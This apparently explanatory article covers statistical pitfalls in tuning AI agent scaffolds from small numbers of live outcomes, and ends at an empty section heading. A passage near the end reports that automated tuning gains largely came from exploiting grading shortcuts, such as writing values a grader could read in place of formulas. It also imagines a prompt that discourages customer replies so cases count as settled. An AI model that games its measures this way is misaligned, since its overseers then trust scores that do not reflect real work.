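# Tuning AI agent scaffolds on small streams of live outcomes

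## What is being tuned, and what the outcomes can tell

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task by choosing what to do next and acting through tools such as database queries, emails or payments. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* names three core components: the model, the tools, and the instructions that define how the agent should behave. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14 of 20 interviewed teams whose agents serve real users used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Such teams can still change the scaffold, which is everything around the model that shapes the agent's behaviour: prompts, tools, memory, control code, thresholds and gates. Many developers call this a "harness", and *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) treats the two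 words as synonyms.

Tuning a scaffold means changing it in response to results. The developer watches what the agent does for real users, works out why some cases went wrong, edits a prompt or a rule, and watches again. But there are often only a handful of results, and they vary from week to week even when nobody has changed anything.

An online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, then pays, refuses or passes the case to staff. Its scaffold contains the instructions that the model receives with every request, the tools for finding orders and sending money, and a gate. A gate is a rule that lets an action through, blocks it or sends it to a person, often by comparing a score with a threshold. In this shop, refunds of up to $100 go out automatically and larger ones wait for staff. Real gates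 are similar. OpenAI advises human oversight for large refunds, and some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have a second model score its confidence in each answer, with low-scoring answers going to an expert.

Each request the agent handles yields one live outcome, which is the result of real use rather than a score on a test set. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the outcome from what the agent reports. An agent may end by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the shop, a success is a request settled correctly, meaning that customers get money if and only if they are entitled to it. The agent produces 20 outcomes a week, and its true success rate, the share it would settle correctly over an endless run of similar requests, is 70%. The developer doesn't know this rate and sees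 only the weekly counts.

### The tuning loop

Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* gives the example of an agent that approves a company's travel requests. The agent seems to work well for its first week, but then the finance department flags a $4,800 trip that went through without a vice-president's approval. The developer opens the trace (the step-by-step record of what the agent did) and sees that the agent never called the tool that checks budgets. The developer adds a rule about cost thresholds. That case now passes, but the override for emergency travel, which used to work, starts escalating everything. The developer then changes the wording, which fixes the emergency case but breaks two others.

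A revision is any change to the scaffold that someone proposes in response to outcomes. The version in use is the incumbent, and the revised version that might replace it is the candidate. Revising the scaffold this way forms an outer loop around the one that runs inside a single task, where an agent tries something, reads the error message and tries again. Nie, Daull and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs*, call the outer loop a learning loop because it accumulates experience across tasks and the result of any single attempt matters less.

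People still propose most revisions, or did until recently. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners with deployed agents between July and October 2025. Of those who described how they built their prompts, 34% wrote them by hand, 45% drafted them by hand with help from a language model, and 9% used software that searches for better prompts automatically. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 builders of software-engineering agents in 2026 and surveyed 80 more. They describe a cycle in which feedback from deployed agents leads to changes in prompts, harnesses and test cases, and 91% of those surveyed agreed with their description of the workflow. One interviewee said that when an agent gets only 70 or 80% of the way, "you go change the prompt or add some skills."

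Automated tuning is now a commercial product. In April 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) previewed a service that reads records of live use and recommends new prompts and tool descriptions. In its announcement, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026), AWS described the earlier practice as manual intervention and intuition. By June the recommendations were generally available, along with A/B tests, which split live traffic between two versions and compare the results (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents*, 2026). Microsoft's product uses a model to read traces of failed runs and propose edits, scores each candidate on a fixed set of cases, and leaves the decision to a developer.

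*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such a loop in real work. It describes an accounting pilot in which an agent drafted 7,000 tax returns in one season. Whenever an accountant corrected a value, the system recorded the agent's proposal, the correction and the figure finally filed. It grouped similar corrections, the team reviewed them, and the coding agent Codex then looked for the cause and proposed a fix for engineers to approve. The share of returns with at least 75% of their fields right rose from a quarter at launch to 86% six weeks later. That is a large change on a lot of data, but the mix of returns also shifted during the season, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one revision.

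When a model proposes the revisions, someone still has to choose how many outcomes it sees before each one. Nie and colleagues gave an optimizing model 1, 3 or 5 examples per update on a set of reasoning tasks, and the best number varied by task. Larger batches often helped early, but the benefit then levelled off. Models also tend to propose one kind of change. In *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), coding agents tried to improve other agents in 105 runs, and prompt edits made up more than half of all changes after the first round, even on tasks that plainly needed new tools.

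### How live outcomes differ from test scores

A test set is a fixed collection of tasks with a way of grading the answers. A developer can run it on the current version and the candidate, and compare the two on identical tasks without customers noticing. The scores are still noisy. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees complained that two runs of an unchanged agent could score differently, which left no way to tell a flaw in the scaffold from chance. Many teams also have no test set. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 worked without one and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Live outcomes are most of the evidence these teams have, and they are less reliable than test scores in several ways.

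Live outcomes are few. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 43% of deployed agents served only hundreds of users, and not every use produces a result that anyone can read. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, so the cases that reach the developer are not a representative sample.

Outcomes also arrive late. AWS warns that the most dangerous failures raise no error and often surface through customers' complaints weeks later. Pan and colleagues give the example of agents used in insurance, whose feedback comes as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. In the refund shop, a payment to a fraudster looks like a success until someone checks the account a month later. The latest week's count is therefore provisional, and a complaint that arrives today may be about a prompt the developer has already replaced.

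Outcomes that share a cause don't count as separate pieces of evidence. If a batch of kettles is faulty, six customers may write about the same kettle in the same week, and a prompt that mishandles one of those requests will probably mishandle all six. Anthropic makes the same point about tests, where several trials may fail because the machine ran short of memory.

Outcomes can also change without any revision because of drift, a change over time in the model, the users or the environment. Lyu and colleagues use the phrase "change nothing, change everything" for one form of drift, in which the provider updates the model and an agent gets better or worse even though its code, prompts and tools are unchanged. Ursekar and colleagues found that scaffolds tuned around one model sometimes improved performance on another and sometimes degraded it substantially, so a provider's update can undo a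 revision that once helped. Users' requests change too, as when a shop gets different refund requests in January than in June. If a developer revises the prompt and compares the week after with the week before, the measured difference includes the effect of any drift between the two weeks.

Live outcomes are also seldom repeatable. The shop can't send the same customer through both versions of the agent, because after the first attempt the money has been paid out or the customer has left. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Hu (2026) studied agents under this restriction, with each task met only once, and found that a method of learning from experience brought no consistent gain on a hard and varied set of tasks. Hu then audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and the evidence supported a fault in the agent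 in only 35 of them. Because Hu chose tasks that agents failed, these proportions can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, but they show that a failed score can be a poor guide to what needs fixing. Srinivasan and colleagues met the same difficulty with live data, where an accountant's correction might reflect an agent's mistake, a personal preference or a figure carried over from last year's return.

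Whether an outcome was good is often open to dispute. *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (LithosAI, 2026) points out that most applications have no automatic way to check whether an answer is right and use a language model as judge, which may score the same record differently on different runs.

### What twenty refunds can show

Weekly success rates vary by chance even when none of these complications applies. Suppose the shop's 20 weekly requests are independent, the results are in by Friday, everyone agrees on what counts as a success, and nothing drifts. If the agent's true success rate is 70%, an average week brings 14 successes. The standard error measures the typical size of the variation around the true rate. For a success rate p measured on n independent outcomes, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.7 × 0.3/20) ≈ 0.102, or about 10 percentage points. The agent will succeed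 on between 12 and 16 requests in 78% of weeks. In about one week in nine, it will succeed on 11 or fewer, a rate of 55% or worse, even though the agent has not changed.

When we compare two weeks, their variances (squared standard errors) add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0105 + 0.0105) ≈ 0.1449, or about 14 points.

Suppose the agent settles 13 of 20 requests correctly in the first week, or 65%. The developer reads the seven failures and adds a paragraph to the prompt about damaged goods. In the second week the agent settles 16 of 20 correctly, or 80%. The 15-point gain is roughly one standard error of the difference.

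The null hypothesis is that the revision changed nothing, so the true success rate was 70% in both weeks. If that were so, two weeks would still differ by three or more successes, in either direction, about 39% of the time. This 39% is the P value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability of a result at least as far from the prediction as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. It is not the probability that the revision did nothing, and it does not account for anything outside those assumptions, such as a developer looking at several comparisons and reporting the best.

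In a conventional test, a difference is significant if its P value is at or below a cut-off, usually 0.05, which the tester should fix before seeing the data. With 20 outcomes a week, and taking the standard error of 14 points as known, the two weeks have to differ by at least six successes, or 30 points, for the difference to be significant. A significant difference is a false positive if the revision has changed nothing. When the true success rate is 70% in both weeks, this happens in about one comparison in eighteen, which is close to the one in twenty implied by the cut-off but not exactly equal because successes come in whole numbers.

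A demanding test is more likely to miss real improvements. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real improvement of a given size. If the new paragraph raises the agent's true success rate from 70% to 80%, a worthwhile gain, the second week will beat the first by six or more successes only about one time in ten. The test's power to detect this improvement is therefore only about 10%.

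Power depends heavily on effect size, so small samples can be enough when a change has a large effect. Anthropic tells teams that 20 to 50 simple test tasks are a great start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large, obvious effects. For example, if a broken payment tool holds an agent's success rate to 30% and a repair raises it to 90%, comparing a week of 20 outcomes before the repair with a week of 20 after it will detect the improvement more than 99 times in 100. But if an agent already succeeds 70% of the time, its remaining failures probably have several causes, and a revision that removes one of them may raise the rate by only a few points.

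A confidence interval presents the same information more usefully, as a range of effects that the data don't rule out. For the change from 13 successes to 16, the 95% interval runs from about −12 to +42 percentage points. The data are about as consistent with a revision that does real harm as with one that nearly ends the shop's problems. The 95% describes the method. Across many valid applications, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect, but the method gives no such guarantee for any single interval. People often get this wrong, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings persist even among those with advanced statistical training. For someone tuning an agent, the serious mistake is to read "not significant" as "no effect", because an interval this wide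 still allows for a large improvement.

These figures assume that the requests are independent. If the week's 20 requests came from five incidents of four requests each, and the requests in each incident succeeded or failed together, the shop would have only five independent outcomes, and the standard error of its weekly rate would be about 20 points instead of 10. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of outcomes, so even four weeks of independent requests would only reduce it from about 10 points to about 5. According to LithosAI, model providers release new families about once a month, so by then the agent may be running on a different model.

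## How often a small-sample revision follows noise

The simplest way to decide on a revision is the greedy rule, which is to run the candidate for a while and keep it if it scores higher than the incumbent. Suppose the refund agent's true success rate is 70% and the developer collects 20 fresh outcomes for each version. Under this rule, the chance of adopting a revision is about 43% if it has no effect, 31% if it lowers the true rate by 5 points, and 57% if it raises the rate by 5 points.

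An adoption is false if the revision doesn't improve true performance. If 20% of the developer's revisions raise true performance by 5 points, 60% have no effect and 20% lower it by 5 points, about three quarters of adoptions are false.

### Working out the rate

X is the incumbent's number of successes, and Y is the candidate's. Both follow a binomial distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k successes in 20 independent attempts. The developer adopts the candidate whenever Y is greater than X.

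If the revision changed nothing, the two versions are equally likely to win. They tie with probability 13.7%, which is the sum of P(X = k)² over every k from 0 to 20. The other 86.3% splits evenly, so the candidate wins 43.1% of the time.

If the true rates differ, the split is no longer even, and the calculation has to add up all the ways in which the candidate can win:

P(adopt) = Σ P(Y = k) × P(X < k)

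This gives 30.5% for a candidate with a true rate of 65% and 57.1% for one with a true rate of 75%. The two results are close because a 5-point improvement adds only one success in 20 on average, while the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of nearly three successes.

Of 100 revisions in the proportions above, 20 help, 60 do nothing and 20 harm. The developer adopts about 11 of those that help, 26 of those that do nothing and 6 of those that harm. So about 32 of the 43 adopted revisions, or 74%, do not help. Before any testing, that share was 80%, so testing on two batches of 20 outcomes barely improves the odds that an adopted revision helps.

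Under these assumptions, the greedy rule accepts helpful revisions more often than harmful ones, so each revision raises the true success rate by about 0.27 points on average. A developer who could identify the helpful revisions perfectly would gain one point per revision, so the greedy rule captures about a quarter of the available improvement. Most of the changes it accepts only make the scaffold longer and harder to understand.

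More data helps less than one might expect. The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, with the same mix of revisions.

| Outcomes per version | Useless revision adopted | Revision that costs 5 points adopted | Revision that adds 5 points adopted | False share of adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 30% | 43% | 76% |
| 20 | 43% | 31% | 57% | 74% |
| 100 | 47% | 20% | 76% | 68% |
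| 500 | 49% | 4% | 96% | 61% |

With 500 outcomes per version, the developer nearly always recognizes a 5-point change in either direction. But the developer also adopts useless revisions slightly more often than before, because ties are rarer and a version with no real advantage still finishes ahead about half the time. Even with unlimited data, 60% of adoptions would be false. Keeping useless revisions out requires a minimum margin, which the greedy rule lacks.

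With 20 outcomes per version, a conventional significance test requires a margin of six successes. Of 1,000 revisions in the same proportions, only about 30 would pass. About 20 of those would not be improvements, and only about 11 of the 200 helpful revisions would pass. The test would let through only about 3 harmful revisions, instead of 61. But under either rule, 20 outcomes are too few for finding 5-point improvements.

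The result also depends on how large the effects are. If helpful revisions added 20 points and harmful ones subtracted 20, the greedy rule would adopt more than 90% of the helpful ones and about 7% of the harmful ones. About 60% of adoptions would still be false, but nearly all of those would be changes with no effect.

### How many revisions are good ideas

The 20% share of helpful revisions is an assumption, and nobody has published a reliable figure for agent scaffolds in live use. The nearest evidence comes from companies' A/B tests of their websites and apps. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected published success rates in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, meaning the share of tested ideas that each company believes were true improvements. The rate was 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. They warn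 that companies count successes differently and that the true rates are unknown.

These success rates can replace the 20% in the greedy calculation. Each version still gets 20 outcomes, and the remaining revisions are still split three to one between useless and harmful. About 59% of adoptions would then be false at Microsoft's rate of 33%, 80% at Bing's rate, 86% at a rate of 10%, and 89% at Airbnb's rate.

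The comparison with agents is loose. Companies such as Booking.com have been improving their products for years and have probably used up the easy ideas, while a new agent may still have obvious faults. Repairing a broken payment tool has well over a 10% chance of helping. Later revisions, such as rewording a paragraph about damaged goods, are more like the ideas these companies test.

The base rate matters even when a result is statistically significant. Kohavi and colleagues use a measure called the false positive risk, which is the probability that a significant improvement is not real. If π is the share of ideas that do nothing, α the significance cut-off and 1 − β the power, then

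false positive risk = (α/2)π / [(α/2)π + (1 − β)(1 − π)]

The significance cut-off is halved because only improvements count. If 10% of revisions truly help, the risk that a significant improvement is noise is 22% at the usual power of 80%, and 53% at 20% power. With 20 outcomes per version, the power to detect a 5-point gain is only about 5%, which raises the risk to 81%.

They apply the formula to a published test of two landing pages. On one page, 3 of 82 visitors took the action the site wanted, compared with 12 of 75 on the other. The reported improvement was 337%, with a P value of 0.009. None of the three authors had seen an effect close to that size in the tens of thousands of tests they had worked on. The test had about 3% power to detect a 10% relative improvement, which would already be large. Even at Microsoft's success rate, the false positive risk was 63%.

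Real experiments with much larger samples show a similar pattern when people stop them early. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) compares several stopping rules on past experiments. Under one rule of thumb, 78 changes would have launched, and 50 of them (64%) would have turned out neutral if the experiments had run to completion. Some of those 50 may have had effects too small for the full experiments to detect.

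### Agents that revise their own prompts

The calculation assumes a mix of good and bad revisions. An experiment can instead have a language model propose revisions, apply the greedy rule, and check each adopted revision on cases not used in the decision. ZayxShawn (2026) did this in *PACE* with three small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

The main task was grade-school arithmetic. In each round, a separate model suggested one edit to the agent's prompt, and the agent tried the old and new prompts on 40 problems that stayed the same in every round. ZayxShawn then checked each adopted edit on a separate audit set of 120 problems, counting the adoption as false if accuracy stayed the same or fell, and as harmful if it fell.

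In the first set of runs, ZayxShawn planted in the prompt an instruction that badly damaged the agent's performance. Removing it was the only large improvement available, and the proposer's other suggestions were noise. Under the greedy rule, the two larger models adopted an average of 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run. Of these, 30% to 42% were false and 10% to 33% were harmful.

ZayxShawn compared the greedy rule with a statistical acceptance test that looks only at the problems on which the two prompts disagree and treats each one as a bet on the new prompt. In all five runs with each model, agents using this test adopted the one real improvement and nothing else. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, final accuracy rose by 57 points under both rules. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 74 points with the test and 54 with the greedy rule, but the greedy results varied so much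 between runs that the 20-point gap could be chance. The more reliable difference is in the standard deviation across runs, which was 4 points with the test and 30 with the greedy rule, because the greedy rule occasionally accepted a harmful edit that undid much of the gain.

The test also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop as soon as the evidence was clear. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems gave the same results in these runs, so the benefit came more from requiring real evidence than from the particular test.

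The second set of runs had no planted fault and no large improvement available, and the agent's answers now varied between attempts, as they do in deployment. Under the greedy rule, agents adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and the audit classed 72% to 100% of them as false. By the end, the smallest model had lost 4.9 points of accuracy. The middle one had lost 3.1 points on average, with a 7-point spread between runs, and the largest had not lost accuracy. With any of the statistical tests, agents adopted fewer than one edit per run and stayed at about their starting accuracy.

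ZayxShawn repeated the experiment on a second arithmetic benchmark and on multiple-choice science questions. With no planted improvement, greedy agents adopted 12 to 16 edits per run, of which 67% to 93% were false.

A larger reused set did not solve the problem. When ZayxShawn varied the set from 20 to 80 problems, the greedy rule's false share was 33% at the smallest size and 42% at the largest. That difference isn't evidence of a trend, because the greedy share also varied between 42% and 53% when ZayxShawn changed only a setting that the greedy rule doesn't use. Each condition was repeated only three to five times.

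The statistical test can lose some of the gain when the real improvement is smaller. ZayxShawn weakened the planted fault so that removing it was worth about 18 points. Agents using the test gained 14 points with no false adoptions. Greedy agents gained all 18, but 17% of their adoptions were harmful. A stricter procedure, which controls errors over the whole stream of tests, missed even the original large improvement at its tightest setting. A developer who expects only tiny gains, and who would rather adopt a few useless edits than miss a useful one, may reasonably prefer a looser rule.

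With only 120 problems, the audit can't reliably detect a gain of one or two points, so some of the "false" adoptions may have helped slightly. In the second set of runs, the audit also tested the agent with its randomness turned off, while the agent made its decisions with randomness on. An edit that made the agent steadier without changing its most likely answers would have looked useless.

### Good candidates that nobody can identify

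A tuning loop that makes no progress may have stopped generating good revisions, or it may be failing to identify them. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that identifying them is the bottleneck. They tested seven methods that automatically revise prompts, written skills, memories or control code, using six models and four agent benchmarks. They completed 1,030 independent tuning runs, with eight for most configurations, and evaluated each run's output repeatedly.

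To check whether good candidates exist, the researchers had a model write 100 skills, short documents of advice for the agent. The agent then tried each skill 16 times on each of 10 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. It succeeded 49.2% of the time with a randomly chosen skill and appeared to succeed 61.8% of the time with the best-scoring skill for each task. But picking the best of 100 noisy scores produces an apparent gain even if the skills are identical, and the researchers calculated that identical skills would have reached 58.4%. Good candidates do exist, but only about 3.4 points of the 12.6-point rise reflect real differences between skills.

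They then tested whether common selection rules could find the better candidates in a second pool of 100 skills. Rules that used one attempt per skill at each task picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Rules that used two attempts picked it 48.6% of the time. Language models that judged the full record of the attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%. About 30% of the skills in the pool made the agent worse, compared with 62% of those accepted on the basis of one attempt, but the second figure is so uncertain that selection may have been no worse than random.

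Much of this failure follows from how few outcomes the rules used. If each skill gets one pass or fail and a coin toss settles ties, the probability of choosing the better skill is one half plus half the difference between their true success rates. A 10-point difference gives only 55%. The refund shop's odds are somewhat better. With 20 outcomes per version and a 5-point difference, the higher scorer is the better version about 64% of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. The experiment shows that one or two attempts are weak evidence, but it doesn't imply that selection is hopeless at every sample size.

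Errors also build up when the winner of one round becomes the version that the next round tries to improve. Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated every intermediate version from runs of two methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, testing each version eight times per task instead of once. The scores recorded during tuning had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on re-evaluation the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Runs of the same method all started from the same version, yet by the last round their true quality had a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points.

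A lucky score can also block later progress. In some runs an ordinary candidate scored 80% by luck and became the incumbent. Later candidates then had to beat that inflated score, and tuning stalled within four rounds. A developer who compares each new week with the best week on record faces the same problem. The greedy calculation above avoids it by scoring the incumbent on 20 fresh outcomes in every comparison.

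When the team averaged 16 attempts per task at every selection step, the mean final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best run's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. This supports the claim that noise was limiting the loop's improvement, though averaging required 16 times as many validation attempts.

The same noise makes published comparisons between tuning methods hard to trust, which matters to a developer choosing one. The team collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variation, and only six averaged over more than one tuning run. The number of runs N that each method needs for 80% power at the usual 0.05 cut-off is

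N = 2 × (2.8/Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

Here Δ is the true difference between two methods, τ is the standard deviation in true quality between runs of one method, and σ is the standard deviation between repeated evaluations of the same result. The 2.8 combines the significance cut-off and the statistical power. On Terminal-Bench, τ and σ combine to about 4.1 points, so detecting a 3.4-point difference takes 23 runs per method. The corresponding numbers of runs for the other three benchmarks were 5, 10 and 19. With one run per method on Terminal-Bench, the best of four methods ranked first 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

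Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks and traced most of them to shortcuts in the grading. On one spreadsheet benchmark, the grader treated every formula as an empty cell. An instruction to write computed values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, even though a spreadsheet user might well prefer the formulas. On a mathematics benchmark, the answer option that a stronger result could be proved was correct in all 85 questions that included it.

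Adding one sentence to the original prompt recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain. After the team repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A live measure can also have shortcuts. If the refund shop counted a request as settled whenever the customer stopped writing, a prompt that discouraged replies would look like a large improvement, and more data would not reveal the mistake.

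A noisy tuning loop can find large faults that have a specific cause, and a few large gains were real. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, two methods that edit control code improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent had kept only the last two steps of its history, and one run gained 29 points by changing that setting alone. On a question-answering benchmark, better searching for sources raised scores by 5 to 8 points, and that gain remained after the repair.

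Both studies use benchmark tasks, which lack the delays, disputes and drift that affect live outcomes. The shop gets new cases each week, so its developer has the advantage of not choosing edits that happen to suit the same 40 problems. Neither study had a person read the failures and propose revisions, and an experienced developer may have better ideas than the models that proposed them.

The choice of model also matters. The three models in *PACE* are far smaller than those most companies deploy, and the smallest showed the clearest loss of accuracy. Zeng and colleagues used much stronger models and found evaluation noise of 3.5 to 4.0 points on Terminal-Bench for all three they tested there. However, they tested candidate selection only on that benchmark and with one model.

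### Why a few cases look like a pattern

People tend to expect a small sample to resemble the population it came from. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this tendency in their 1971 paper *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*. People reason as if the law of large numbers, under which very large samples come close to the true rate, applied to small samples too.

Tversky and Kahneman asked 84 people at professional meetings of psychologists about an experiment with 20 subjects that had given a significant result. If the researcher tests 10 more subjects, what is the probability that the new group will give a significant result on its own? The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer is about 48%, because a group half the size gives much weaker evidence even if the first experiment measured the effect exactly. Most of the respondents greatly overestimated how well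 a small result would repeat, even though they had training in statistics.

Tversky and Kahneman observed that people who expect small samples to closely resemble the population seldom put a surprising result down to chance, because they can find a causal explanation for it. A developer reading an agent's failures can find one especially easily. Suppose refund requests fail for five equally common reasons, and the developer reads seven failures. About two times in three, at least three of the seven will share a reason. That reason will look like the agent's main weakness, and the developer will add a paragraph to the prompt to address it. The failures and their shared reason are real, but that reason seems more important than the other four only because of chance.

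The next week's results often seem to confirm the diagnosis. A revision that makes no difference can beat the incumbent only by luck, but when it does so on 20 outcomes each, it wins by about 13 points on average. The developer then sees what looks like a large improvement from a targeted fix to a plausible cause.

Published research can go wrong in the same way. In 2023 a marketing journal reported that rounding the corners of elements on a web page raised the click rate by 55%. The test had 919 visits, with 32 clicks on the square version and 53 on the rounded one, and the difference was statistically significant. In *Power Analysis is Essential* (2026), Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. The estimated improvements were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was significant.

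AI agents that run experiments make the mistake too. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models long research tasks and published the notes that one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote after finishing. Its task was to choose training examples to make a small language model better at following instructions. This differs from tuning a scaffold but involves the same loop of proposing, measuring and revising.

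Before any training, the small model scored 0.48 on a quick check of 50 prompts. In the second round the agent's selection scored 0.52, and the agent took this as a real improvement. The difference was two prompts, 26 correct instead of 24, and each score had a standard error of about 7 points. The agent spent the next six rounds trying to reproduce or beat the result, with more than 20 minutes of computing time for each round of training. (Elsewhere in the same notes it puts the detour at about eight rounds.)

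The agent eventually switched to the full set of 541 prompts, which cut the standard error to about 2 points. None of its selections had beaten the untrained model, and at best it matched the original score by training on only eight examples. For future runs, it recommended checking how much an unchanged model's score varies before trusting any result.

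## Measuring ordinary variation before changing anything

The check that DeepSeek-V4-Pro recommended too late for its own task is a form of A/A test. In an A/A test, a developer runs two identical versions of an agent as if they were different and records how much their results differ. The typical difference is the noise floor, and the developer can't attribute a smaller difference to a revision.

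In the refund shop, the developer runs two identical copies of the current scaffold and assigns each request to one of them by coin toss. Each copy gets about 10 of the week's 20 requests. With a true success rate of 70%, the weekly difference between the copies has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3/10) ≈ 0.205, or about 20 percentage points. One week gives only one difference, so the developer repeats the test for several weeks and compares the standard deviation of the weekly differences with the predicted 20 points. If it is much larger, something is affecting one copy and not the other, such as a slow server or a fault in the code that counts successes.

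The coin toss spreads each faulty batch of kettles and each bad day over both copies, so their effects largely cancel. They don't cancel when a developer compares this week with last week, so the developer needs to know how much weeks differ when the scaffold stays the same. Any stretch of the record in which nobody revised the scaffold can be used to estimate this. The stretch should be long, because a standard deviation estimated from eight weeks is uncertain by about a quarter. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs, which reduces the uncertainty to about 16%.

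A significance test can't replace this measurement if the test omits a source of variation. Jarmak describes a 2018 experiment in which Reimers and Gurevych compared single scores from two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons were significant at the 0.05 cut-off, about five times the nominal rate. The test results were correct for the two runs being compared, but they couldn't account for how much each system's score would vary between runs, because each system was run only once.

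### Variation from the model and the infrastructure

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary when nothing changes between runs. They combined three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings into 12 configurations, and ran each one ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

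Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At temperature 0 it should always choose the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly. In practice, rounding errors, hardware differences and the way servers batch requests still change some choices, and the standard deviations at temperature 0 were 1.0 to 1.8 points. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. In one, the model wrote that it would search for a piece of code, looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote that it would check the source, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

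Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the agent's performance. One model's success rate on one scaffold fell from 31% to 20%. A developer who lowers the temperature only for testing is therefore measuring a different agent from the one customers use.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs each version needs for 80% power at the 0.05 significance level. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each run covers 500 tasks, so 36 runs are 18,000 attempts per version. Across the standard deviations they observed, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 2 to 13 runs per version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 8 to 51.

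In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran 432 configurations of an agent five times each on four scientific tasks. In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished the task in some runs but not in others, and this figure ranged from 18% to 72% across tasks. Among serious attempts, differences between configurations explained 46% of the variance in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 54%. Averaging five runs raises the share due to configurations to about 81%, which fits their advice to use about five runs per configuration. These numbers don't carry over to other work.

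Some of the variation between runs comes from the machines. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports that in internal experiments at Anthropic, scores on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and least resources. The remedy is to give the agent enough time and memory that a little more makes no difference, then keep those settings fixed. Terminal-Bench used this method for version 4.0 of its tasks and reports fewer timeouts and errors.

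A developer who uses a hosted model can't keep the provider's infrastructure constant. *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025.

### Variation from the cases

Running the same tasks again leaves out a large part of the noise. The agent will meet new requests next week, some harder than others, and no amount of repetition on old requests shows how much that matters. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two parts with the law of total variance:

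total variance = variance between cases + average variance within a case

Suppose the refund developer replays 20 saved requests many times in a test copy that can't send money. The agent always settles 12 of them correctly, always fails on 4, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 4. Its overall success rate is 70%, so the total variance of one outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the outcomes of the last four requests vary on replay, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages out to 0.05 over all 20 requests. The other 0.16 comes from differences between requests.

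A developer who only replays the same 20 requests will therefore see scores vary with a standard deviation of √(0.05/20), or 5 points. Across fresh batches of 20, the standard deviation will be √(0.21/20), or about 10 points, so replays alone capture only half the noise. The figures from Bjarnason and colleagues also cover only repeated runs on the same tasks. One of their agents solved 63.5% of tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points over repeated runs, but its score on a fresh set of 500 similar tasks would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

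Replays still help the developer decide whether to repeat cases or add new ones. Running each case several times makes a test much sharper if most of the variance is within cases, but if most is between cases, as in this example, the developer needs more cases. The developer doesn't have this choice with live outcomes, because each request arrives once and its outcome includes both kinds of variation.

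### Variation from the calendar

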